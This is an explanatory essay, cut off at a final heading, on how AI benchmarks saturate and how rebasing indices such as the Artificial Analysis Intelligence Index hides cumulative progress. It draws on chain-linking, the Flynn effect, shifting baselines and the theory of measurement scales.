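# Measuring AI progress when benchmarks saturate: stable units, fixed baselines and alarms for cumulative change

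## How AI benchmarks reach their ceilings

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks can be exam questions, programming jobs or mathematics problems, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. Developers publish such scores when they release a model. Most of the attention goes to frontier models, meaning the most capable ones in existence at a given time. (The label moves. GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020, and nobody would call it one now.)

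The best score on a benchmark, plotted against the date, is a simple progress indicator, a quantity people follow over the years to judge how far AI capability has advanced. A company may use an indicator to choose between two models, and a forecaster may use it to study the trend. A developer or regulator may use it to set a trigger, a value at which somebody has to act, for instance by running extra safety tests before a release. All of these uses require the indicator to change when capability changes, but benchmark scores eventually stop doing so.

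MMLU is the standard example. It is a multiple-choice exam from 2020 on subjects from history to genetics, and random guessing gets 25% of it right. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, follows its scores from 32.4% for GPT-2 and 43.9% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4. Then came a crawl, to 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting the number. There was little left to report. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers every sound question correctly ends up near 93%. MMLU had reached saturation, the state in which leading models score so near a test's ceiling that it no longer separates them. (The ceiling, as here, can lie below 100%.)

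### The S-curve

The crawl at the top needs no slowdown in the models to explain it. A simple formula produces the same shape:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

Here p is the share of tasks that a model gets right, and capability and difficulty are numbers on the same scale. When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Now let capability grow in equal steps of 2 while the test stays the same.

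| Capability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in points | Failures per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 500 |
| 2 | 88% | 38 | 119 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 10 | 18 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The model improves by the same amount at each step, multiplying its odds of success (right answers per wrong answer) by e², or about 7.4. But someone who saw only the scores would conclude that progress had nearly stopped by the last row. The ceiling can also disable a trigger, because a rule that waits for a ten-point jump can never fire again once the best score has passed 90%.

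The curve is symmetrical, so scores also change slowly near the bottom. A model that climbs from −6 to −4 goes from 0.25% to only 1.8%, so scores on a very hard new test can stay near zero for a long time before rising quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI fits curves of this kind to real scores and finds, as the formula predicts, that models with a wide range of capabilities get almost the same score near 0% and near 100%. Real benchmarks also differ in how steep their curves are. A benchmark with a steeper curve saturates faster and can separate models only over a narrower range.

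Chance also affects capability estimates more near the ceiling. Suppose a test has 41 problems. In the middle of the range, one more right answer (21 instead of 20) raises the formula's capability estimate by about 0.1. Going from 39 to 40 raises it by 0.7, and going from 40 to 41 makes it infinite. Near the ceiling, one lucky guess or one faulty problem can therefore change the estimate more than a real difference between two models does.

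### Other reasons for a misleading score

Contamination occurs when test answers leak into the training data, so a model can repeat a solution instead of working it out. This raises scores without a matching rise in capability, so a benchmark can saturate early. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes saturation both to better models and to contamination, since developers have probably trained models on many of the test sets.

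Scores can also flatten because models have stopped improving. A saturated benchmark can't distinguish this from continued progress, because its scores stay flat either way. A harder test can settle the question. If models that tie on the old benchmark score differently on the harder one, the old benchmark had reached its ceiling.

The top models can also tie at a score well short of a benchmark's ceiling, which Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call stagnation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. The models may share a weakness, or the test may be broken. The paper cites OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, many of the tasks that models kept failing had checks that rejected working code.

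### How many benchmarks are full

The same study is the most systematic attempt so far to count saturated benchmarks and find out what delays saturation. Akhtar and colleagues took candidates from 61 reports by large AI developers and from widely cited papers, added others to fill gaps, and settled on 60 text-only benchmarks between 1 and 114 months old. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. The definition does not include human performance, because models can pass the human score and still differ clearly from one another.

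One study of 60 benchmarks measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. If this ratio is R, the saturation index is e^(−R²), which is near 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error and near 0 when it is much larger. The study counts a benchmark as saturated if its index is at least 0.7. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 met that threshold, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

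That count depends heavily on how the study calculates the standard error. The study replaces the number of questions with its square root so that a few very large test sets do not dominate. For example, if a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, the square root gives an index of 0.78 and the benchmark counts as saturated. With the full 10,000, the same gap is almost five standard errors wide and the index is practically zero. In the study's sensitivity check, switching between the two methods left only 18% of the benchmarks in the same one of five bands, though their ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore fairly reliable, but the claim that nearly half are saturated is much less so. The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, however low it is, so some of the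 29 may have stalled with room left to improve.

Older benchmarks were more often saturated: 54.5% of those more than five years old, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. This trend alone is weak enough that it could be chance, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analyzed all the benchmark properties together. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

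The study detected no effect from hiding test sets, and concludes that secrecy alone does not protect a benchmark from saturation in the long term. That may well be true, but only 4 of its 60 benchmarks had hidden test sets, too few to be strong evidence. The study also found no meaningful difference between answer formats, and this result is better supported because it compares 31 benchmarks that asked for free-form answers with 28 that offered fixed choices. After the researchers adjusted for age, multilingual benchmarks no longer looked more durable than English-only ones, which were older.

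Expert involvement seemed to delay saturation. Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age, and a few, such as the puzzle test ARC-AGI, still separated the leading models after long use. The length of the delay is less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for that model on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same family, and a set of problems that professional mathematicians wrote in 2025 lasted fourteen months.

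### FrontierMath Tier 4

That set was an extension of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. When the original came out in November 2024, the best models solved 2% of it. A month later, OpenAI's o3 scored 25% (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 420*), and Epoch began building a harder set. Tier 4 followed in July 2025, with 50 research-level problems by professors and postdoctoral researchers. "Some of the problems we can barely solve ourselves," said the mathematician Ken Ono. Across all of Epoch's runs, models had solved three, by making correct simplifying assumptions that they had not justified. Epoch suggested on its page of sample problems that some might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

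*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports a best score of about 5% at launch and a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives the launch score as 6.3%, achieved by OpenAI's o4-mini. Two of Tier 4's 50 problems were public samples, and 6.3% is three correct answers out of the other 48, so the two launch figures differ by less than one problem.

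GPT-5 Pro set a record in October 2025 by solving six of the 48 Tier 4 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Around that time, the benchmark's makers expected FrontierMath to saturate in the next year or two, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, and Tier 4 was saturated by September.

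The last column of this table uses the formula above to turn each score back into capability minus difficulty, as if all the problems were equally hard.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test | Implied capability minus difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (July 2025) | 6.3% | original | −2.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 13% | original | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (2026) | 38% | original | −0.5 |
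| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 83.0% | revised | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 90.2% | revised | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% | revised | 3.7 |

The jump from 38% to 83% looks six times as large as the one from 90.2% to 97.6%. On the capability scale the two are 2.1 and 1.5. (The second figure rests on three problems, so it is shaky, for the reason given earlier.)

The third column matters too, because the first and last scores come from different tests. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch repaired 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, two of them public. The repairs must account for some of the rise, since a model cannot earn a point on a problem whose official answer is wrong. But even if GPT-5.4 Pro had kept its 18 right answers and gained all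 12 repaired problems, it would have solved only 30 of the 41 non-public problems, or 73%. Later models also benefited from a tenfold increase, in November 2025, in the amount of text a model may process per problem, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes. These changes do not come close to explaining a rise from three problems solved to all but one.

Contamination is a fair suspicion because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions. Epoch held back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. This is the opposite of what a leak would produce, though with so few problems the comparison could detect only a large one.

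量子位 reports that Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated once Astra had solved the last problem that no model had ever solved. The study of 60 benchmarks uses a different standard, based on whether the leading models are tied. Its index is 0.44 for the last three scores in the table (three models instead of the usual five), which indicates only moderate saturation. The leading models' scores still differed, but the next model could score at most one problem higher than Astra, however much better it was.

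Mathematics still had problems that AI models could not solve, and the models were still improving. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, published in September 2026, reported the first results on 68 significant unsolved problems of Paul Erdős. Astra solved two within the budget of $300 per problem, and four other leading models solved none. Tests outside mathematics were also nearing their ceilings, including the timed software tasks of the evaluation group METR, which Lee described in April 2026 as close to saturation.

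Some benchmark builders are not alarmed by saturation. In Epoch AI's May 2026 podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the host remarks that most benchmarks now last months and very good ones a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, replies that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, lasted two years because its makers had paid for thorough expert review. He adds that even a benchmark that is saturated on release is useful, since it turns a vague impression of what models can do into a number. He is right about measuring what models can do now, but tracking progress over time requires a test on which scores can still rise, and a new test once models saturate it.

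## How rebasing hides cumulative change

Rebasing means changing an indicator's tasks, scale or comparison point so that later values are measured from a new starting point. Replacing a saturated test with a harder one is an example. It gives scores room to rise again, but a model that scored 90% on the old test may score 10% on the new one, and a chart of current scores would then drop by 80 points even though the model is the same. The four ways to rebase differ considerably in how much information they lose.

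Replacing the tasks loses the most information, because the old and new scores come from different questions. Readers can convert one score into the other only if some of the same models have been run on both tests.

Rescaling changes only the labels, as a switch from Fahrenheit to Celsius does, and anyone with the formula can reverse it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. The scale is arbitrary, according to Epoch AI, which set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience and may revisit those choices. Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If Epoch moved Sonnet to 0 and GPT-5 to 100, Astra would score 180, and its lead over GPT-5 would still be four-fifths of GPT-5's lead over Sonnet.

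Re-estimating old values means correcting them with better data or better grading. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, re-estimated its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark scores. It replaced the AI models that grade three of its tests, updated a fourth test and restated all its published scores (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most scores changed by less than a point, and the largest change was a gain of 2.7 points. METR has also revised its estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete. Re-estimation usually improves a series, because old and new models stay on one scale. But the original values are worth keeping, because without them nobody can check whether a trigger should have gone off given the numbers available at the time.

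The company added that the rankings had stayed largely the same. That is much less reassuring to someone measuring total change than to someone choosing a model, because total change also depends on the distances between models. For example, Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated model quality from 4,605 benchmark scores and used it to build a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, which fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged for contamination kept the models in almost exactly the same order (an agreement of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but moved the price index by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the headline figure.

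The fourth way is to move the comparison point to the latest model. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, reports that Astra scored 6 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten such gains would total 60 points, but a reader who sees only the newest gap would see 6 each time. Readers can recover the total by adding up every gap, if all the gaps are on the same scale. Some risk assessments also use a moving comparison point, judging a new model against those already on the market.

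### Three tests, one climb

Suppose leading models improve from 10 to 90 on test A. The publisher then replaces it with a harder test B, on which the model that scored 90 on test A scores 10. Models improve to 90 again, and the publisher replaces test B with test C in the same way.

| Test | Score at the start | Score at the end | Linked score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 10 | 90 | 170 |
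| C | 10 | 90 | 250 |

Someone following the current scores sees the same 80-point climb three times. An alarm set for a total rise of 100 points would never go off, because the score on a single test can't rise that much.

The last column comes from chain-linking, a method statisticians use for price indexes when they change the basket of goods. One model scored 90 on A and 10 on B, so adding 80 points to any score on B converts it to A's scale. For scores on C, the adjustment is 160 points. The total rise is then 240 points.

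Those 240 points aren't percentages of anything, so it is safer to add up capability using the S-curve formula given earlier. In that formula, a score of 10% puts capability 2.2 below the test's difficulty, and a score of 90% puts it 2.2 above. Each climb therefore adds 4.4, and the three together add 13.2. Each climb takes a model from nine failures per success to nine successes per failure, which multiplies its odds of success by 81. Three climbs multiply the odds of success on a task of any fixed difficulty by about 530,000, but a final score of 90 shows none of this growth.

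Linking has a price, since each conversion is an estimate. Suppose each link is typically off by 2 points, in a random direction, and the errors have nothing to do with one another. Some of them cancel, so the typical error of the whole chain grows with the square root of the number of links:

error after n links = √(n × 2²) = 2√n

The accumulated linking error is 2 points after one link, 4 after four links and 6 after nine. Whether an error of 6 points matters depends on how much the models gained between links. If models gain 80 points on each of ten tests, the total gain is 800 points and the error is trivial. If the publisher changes tests after every 6 points of progress, the total gain over ten tests is only 60 points, and the same error is a tenth of it. Frequent small revisions are therefore harder to link accurately than a few large ones.

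Converting scores between two tests can be easier in one respect when the tests are closer in difficulty, because more models have informative scores on both. In the example, test B is so much harder than test A that a model scoring 50% on A would get 1.2% on B. Only models near the top of A help estimate the conversion, and a single lucky answer has a large effect that close to the ceiling.

The square-root rule also fails when the errors are in the same direction, which contamination could cause. A test that is about to be replaced has had years to leak into training data, while its replacement is new, so the models used to link the two may have inflated scores on the old test only. If that adds 2 points at every link, the errors accumulate instead of cancelling, and nine links overstate progress by 18 points.

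### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The published version history of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis keeps with its methodology, runs from version 1.0 in January 2024 to version 5.0.1 in November 2026. Seven new versions came out between June and October 2026 alone. These are the larger changes of that year:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main tests added | Tests removed | Top score before and after |
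|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | GDPval-AA (office work), AA-Omniscience (knowledge), CritPt (physics) | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | 73 → 50 |
| 4.1 | June | newer versions of three tests | IFBench | 64.9 → 60 |
| 4.2 and 4.3 | 4 and 7 September | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPQA Diamond, 𝜏³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 66 → 53 |
| 5.0 | 27 October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam | 53 (in early September) → 58 |

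VentureBeat reported the fall from 73 to 50. In June, Claude Fable 5 led both before and after the change. Artificial Analysis gave it 64.9 on the day of its launch and 60 a week later. Someone who recorded the top score in December 2025 and again in October 2026 would have 73 and 58, and might conclude that AI had got worse.

The September change is the best one for trying out a link, because five models have published scores from before and after it. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis announced that Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 66, the highest score it had ever measured. Six days later, it listed the same model at 53.

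| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | 8 |

The average drop is 11.8 points, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so linking through a single model would give an error of about 2 points per link, as in the example above. Linking through all five would reduce it to about 1 point, if these five are a fair sample. But the choice of model can matter more than these errors suggest, since the amount added to every new score would range from 8 points if linked through Astra to 14 if linked through Sol.

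Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, is the exception because the new tests suited it. Its measured improvement over its predecessor, Sol, depended on the version of the index. The two were level on version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis reported Astra 4 points ahead on version 4.2, and it was 6 points ahead on version 4.3. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that models do by typing commands, had a weight of 10%. Astra scored 59% on it and Sol 40%, which explains nearly 2 of the 6 points.

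Many readers were looking at the superseded version. *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1*, published on 9 September by the small French site Le Recul, criticised comparisons of the two models that still reported a 66–61 win for Anthropic. Both scores came from that version, and the models were tied on the current one.

Linking scores across versions gives a rough estimate of how much progress the headline numbers leave out. On version 4.0, the top score rose from 50 in January to 64.9 in June, when Fable 5 came out. Fable 5.1 then beat Fable 5 by 4 points on version 4.1.1. If a point is worth about the same on both versions, Fable 5.1, the best model in early September, would have scored about 69 on January's tests. That is a gain of about 19 points in eight months, during which the headline score rose from 50 to 53.

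Rebasing can also exaggerate progress. Between 7 September and 27 October, the headline top score rose from 53 to 58. Astra's score rose from 53 to 57 over the same period, so most of the apparent gain came from the change of tests. Comparisons between groups of models changed too. Artificial Analysis wrote that the gap between the leader and the best open-weights model (one whose developer lets others download it) had widened from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 on version 5.0. The wider gap may reflect a real weakness in the open models, which did poorly on the new science tasks, but it is not evidence that they fell 9 points further behind in October.

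Links between versions also disappear if nobody preserves them. Sebastian Raschka, who maintains a gallery of language models, updated it to version 5.0 at the start of November and recorded any model without a published version 5.0 total as N/A, even if it had a score on the previous version. That is the right way to keep one column consistent, but the table can't be used for linking if it leaves out scores for the older models that connect the new version to earlier ones.

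### Renorming intelligence tests

IQ tests have had this problem for most of a century. The publisher gives a test to a large, representative sample of the population and sets the average score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. Every couple of decades, the publisher revises the test, recruits a new sample and sets the average at 100 again. A chart of average IQ at each revision would be flat at 100, however much people's ability to answer the questions had changed.

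The rise is visible only when the same people take both an old and a new test. *The Mean IQ of Americans* (Flynn, 1984) collected 73 studies in which people had done so, with about 7,500 participants in all. They scored higher against the older norms. From the sizes of the gaps, Flynn calculated that average performance in the United States had risen by 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or 0.3 points a year. At that rate, someone who scores 100 on a newly normed test would score about 106 on twenty-year-old norms. The gain is now known as the Flynn effect. Flynn found it by chain-linking tests through the people who took them, as one can chain-link benchmarks through AI models.

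Renorming can also move people across a fixed threshold. In the United States, an IQ of about 70 has long been part of the criteria for diagnosing intellectual disability. Kanaya, Scullin and Ceci (2003), in *The Flynn Effect and U.S. Policies*, studied the records of schoolchildren tested more than once by psychologists. Children near the cut-off lost 5.6 points on average when their second test was newly normed, and they were more likely to receive the diagnosis than similar children who retook the old test. Rebasing an AI index would usually cause the opposite error, with models escaping a rule that should cover them. If a rule required extra safety checks for any model scoring above 60, Claude Fable 5.1 would have needed them on 1 September 2026 and been exempt on 7 September.

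Adding up the gaps assumes that the old and new tests measure the same thing in the same way, and any linked AI series depends on the same assumption. *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant Over Time?* (Wicherts et al., 2004) checked it in five sets of test data from different generations and found that it did not hold. Scores on some subtests had risen by more than a general gain in the underlying abilities could explain. People had certainly got better at the tests, but they had not necessarily become more intelligent by the same number of points. GPT-6 Astra's uneven gains across versions of the Intelligence Index raise the same doubt about AI.

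### How people's own baselines move

Even a perfectly linked chart may not impress people who got used to each new level as it came. The idea goes back to the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly (1995), whose one-page essay *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* argued that each generation of researchers takes the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measures losses from there. When the next generation starts, the stocks are smaller, and that becomes the new normal. Pauly supported this with anecdotes rather than data. In one, a colleague's grandfather in the 1920s was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark.

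Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) later tested the idea in *Rapidly Shifting Environmental Baselines Among Fishers of the Gulf of California*, interviewing 108 fishers from three generations. The oldest named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing grounds as the youngest. They all worked the same sea, so the difference came from how much of its past each had seen.

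People adjust to changes in the weather over years instead of generations. Moore and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies May Obscure Public Perception of Climate Change*, analysed more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States from 2014 to 2016. For each county and week, they compared the number of posts about the weather with how unusual the temperature was for that place and season. People commented on unusual temperatures at first, but commented less if they had experienced similar temperatures in recent years. The researchers estimated that people base their idea of normal weather on the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier. The mood of the posts did not improve in the same way, which suggests that people still minded the heat after they had stopped remarking on it.

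A baseline like this can hide a rise of any size. If people compare today's temperature with the plain average from two to eight years ago, they are comparing it with conditions about five years back. Under steady warming, the difference is always five years' worth, however many decades the warming has lasted. Moore and colleagues projected their own, more detailed baseline through the twenty-first century and found that temperatures would hardly ever stand out clearly from it. A report that compares each new AI model with the previous one can hide cumulative change in the same way, over months instead of years.

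The form of a chart can counteract some of this. In *Binary Climate Data Visuals Amplify Perceived Impact of Climate Change*, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed people one of two records of the same warming trend. One group saw a continuous quantity, such as the average winter temperature, and the other saw a yes-or-no fact for each year, such as whether the local lake froze. Across experiments with 799 participants, the yes-or-no group judged the impact of climate change to be greater by 0.40 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Follow-up experiments with another 398 people suggested that this was because the yes-or-no charts created the illusion of a sudden shift. A chart of whether AI could do some job in each year might likewise get more attention than a rising curve, but partly by misleading readers into seeing a jump that didn't happen.

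None of these studies tested people who read AI charts for a living, and several of the results probably do not carry over. Fishers had no archive of earlier catches, while old benchmark scores are easy to look up. Twitter users were remarking on the weather without being asked to estimate a trend. A professional forecaster is more like Flynn than like a Twitter user, and can look up the first value in the series and subtract it from the latest. The estimate of two to eight years doesn't transfer to AI either, because it comes from a quantity that fluctuates weekly around a slow trend. The studies do support a more modest worry, that people who rely on impressions will tend to compare the present with the recent past. Experts also rely on impressions when the archived scores are in incompatible units.

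### The case for rebasing

An index that was never revised would also hide change. Models were close to the maximum score on the exam questions and contest problems that Artificial Analysis dropped in January 2026, so an index made of them would have gone nearly flat just as models were learning to carry out long projects on their own. It would also have measured the wrong thing for most of its users, since someone choosing a model to maintain software in 2026 has little use for tiny differences in scores on school competition mathematics. VentureBeat described the move from 73 to 50 as a way to restore headroom, and it did restore headroom for comparing current models.

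Public tests also become less trustworthy as they age, because developers can tune their models to the questions, deliberately or not. The recent versions of the index were partly meant to make this harder. Tests with private questions or answers rose from 20% of the index's weight in version 4.1 to 40% in version 4.2 and 60% in version 5.0. Keeping the old tests for continuity would have meant keeping those most open to gaming.

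When Artificial Analysis announced version 4.2 of its Intelligence Index, it wrote that it had held back updates to keep the index stable through several big model launches, but that the frontier was now moving too fast to wait any longer. With version 5.0, it launched a separate Progress Index, which it describes as a single scale, consistent over time, for comparing models released years apart. Its charts of progress over time now use that scale, while the Intelligence Index still ranks current models.

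Rebasing is a problem when the publisher doesn't link the new scale to the old one. A publisher can change its tests as often as it likes if it also runs a few older models on the new tests and prints their old and new scores side by side. This overlap costs more each year. The most expensive model on sale in June cost $1.78 per task on version 4.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task on version 5.0. The older models must also still be available. And if a series of linked tests starts with exam questions and ends with changes to real software, the skills being tested will have changed several times, so even with no linking error, it may be unclear what a point on the scale measures.

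## Whether AI capability can have a unit at all

Adding up gains across a series of linked tests makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of capability throughout the series. For that, AI would need a reference unit for capability that keeps its meaning over the years. The metre is such a unit for length, but it is much less clear that capability can have one.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

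Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how freely one can change the numbers without losing what they mean. On an ordinal scale only the order matters, so any other numbers in the same order would do as well. One of his examples is the hardness of minerals, which geologists rank by seeing which mineral scratches which. An interval scale also has equal steps. One can multiply its values by a positive constant and add another constant, as in turning Celsius into Fahrenheit, but squaring them would ruin it. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero as well, which leaves only multiplication, as in turning feet into inches. (An attribute can move up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention later hardness tests that give a ratio scale.)

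Celsius temperatures can show how large one rise is relative to another, but not how many times hotter one temperature is than another. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is half as large as a rise from 20°C to 40°C, and this is also true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 36 degrees. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, 10°C is 283 and 20°C is 293, which is about 3.5% higher.

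Stevens classified intelligence scores as ordinal, though he thought they were meant to approximate an interval scale. If an AI index is also ordinal and stands at 10, 20 and 40 in three successive years, those scores can be replaced with any others that keep the same order.

| Version of the index | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 20 | 40 | speeding up |
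| Base-2 logarithm | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.3 | steady |
| 100 − 400/original | 60 | 80 | 90 | slowing down |

If only the order is real, all three rows are equally good descriptions of the same models.

### Thermometers before a theory of heat

Temperature didn't come with equal steps either, so people had to construct them. They made considerable progress before anyone had a sound theory of heat. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Hasok Chang's history of the same name, lists the fixed points that early investigators tried, which were phenomena they believed always occurred at the same temperature. These included melting butter, deep caves, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and, for Isaac Newton, blood heat.

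The boiling point of water was less fixed than people hoped, although it had looked like a better choice. In 1776, when the Royal Society set up a committee on the problem, even the best thermometers gave boiling points that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Air pressure explained part of this. Jean-André De Luc also found that water boiled only at about 112°C after he spent four weeks shaking the air out of it. Henry Cavendish's remedy was to put the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. This worked partly because dust in ordinary air helps steam condense, which nobody knew at the time.

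Investigators could check a fixed point before they had thermometers because they had thermoscopes, instruments that show which of two things is warmer but not by how much. So they first ranked temperatures, then established fixed points, and then created a numbered scale.

Assigning numbers between the fixed points was harder. Thermometers with different liquids agreed at 0 and 100, where their makers had set them, but disagreed in between. When mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water 26. Nobody had a true temperature to check them against. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault asked an easier question, whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. According to the NYU notes, he found that when an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer read 354.0 if made with ordinary glass and 360.5 if made with crystal. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed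 within about 0.3 degrees of each other. Regnault chose air for this consistency, a choice that required almost no assumptions about the nature of heat.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each standard relies on a cruder one and later corrects it. "We start from where we stand," he says in *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, an episode of The HPS Podcast.

### Lewis's argument

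Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that AI capability has no interval scale yet, and may never have one. Calling progress exponential, or a new model a big leap, requires at least an interval scale because it compares sizes. "Ten times better" requires a ratio scale. But the available numbers are test scores, and getting from a score to capability in the sense people care about takes two inferences, first from the score to the skill the test is about, and then from that skill to capability.

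Both steps usually preserve order, so someone who beats you on a maths test is probably better at maths. They preserve sizes only if both are close to laws of nature. This is occasionally true, and a person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Football is more typical. Running speed has a unit and helps a footballer, but footballing ability isn't proportional to it. The shape of a progress curve may therefore come from the measure rather than the capability. Lewis compares the curve to a reflection in a funhouse mirror, which stretches some parts and squeezes others. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent in reliability may be all that matters, while for scientific discovery even a 1% success rate could be transformative.

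Raw benchmark scores do little more than rank systems. For example, scoring 6 out of 10 on a maths test does not make someone 50% better at maths than a person who scores 4.

Elo ratings, which chess players use, do better. They are calculated from win rates and correspond to a quantity called Bradley–Terry strength. This has a true zero (a player who always loses), and doubling it doubles a player's odds of beating any given opponent. If a benchmark is treated as an opponent, a model scoring 50% has twice the strength of one scoring 33%. In chess, being good means almost nothing more than winning, although even there Lewis hesitates to call an engine that never loses to people infinitely better than they are. But a model that beats another at programming 999 times in 1,000 is not a thousand times better at programming. Bertrand and colleagues add, in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World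 Games Are Transitive, Not Additive*, that Elo can fail to recover the right ranking component even in some simple games where the players have a consistent order.

Lewis compares the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to IQ. He accepts its arbitrary zero (Epoch AI once put GPT-5 at 2.7 instead of 150), but objects that the sizes of its steps depend on an assumed curve between capability and score. On the usual S-curve, going from 50% to 73% is as large a gain as going from 88% to 95%. On a straight line, the first gain is more than three times as large as the second, and a straight line with its ends cut off fits Epoch's data about equally well. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because the broad trend looks much the same either way. He worries more about the assumption that all the benchmarks have a curve of the same shape, and about benchmark makers choosing tasks that separate the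 models available at the time. If newer tests spread small differences over more points, the index could climb steadily while real progress slowed.

He compares prediction loss, a model's average error in guessing the next piece of text, to reaction time, which can be measured objectively, but being twice as fast does not make someone twice as clever. He also uses vocabulary as an example, since going from 2,000 words to 3,000 is a different achievement from going from 30,000 to 31,000.

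The remaining candidate is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. It has a true zero and meaningful multiples, but minutes work poorly as a unit of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so in minutes that single update, a gain of 426, would be a greater advance than all progress up to Opus 4.5. In doublings, the update is worth 1.3 and the climb from one minute to 293 is worth 8.2. Lewis suggests that the exponential trend mostly reflects how people take disproportionately longer as tasks get harder for them. The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than the outsiders it paid to do some of the same tasks.

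The comparison with the dawn of time is less damaging than it sounds, because anything that doubles regularly gains more in its latest doubling than in all its earlier history. That would be true of a savings account, and money is still measurable. Lewis partly concedes the point. He calls the comparison perhaps a cheap shot, and notes that on the stricter 80% horizon the update was only 40% as large as everything before it. But he is right that few people would describe the two models that way, and therefore that minutes are not the same thing as capability.

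### When two measures agree

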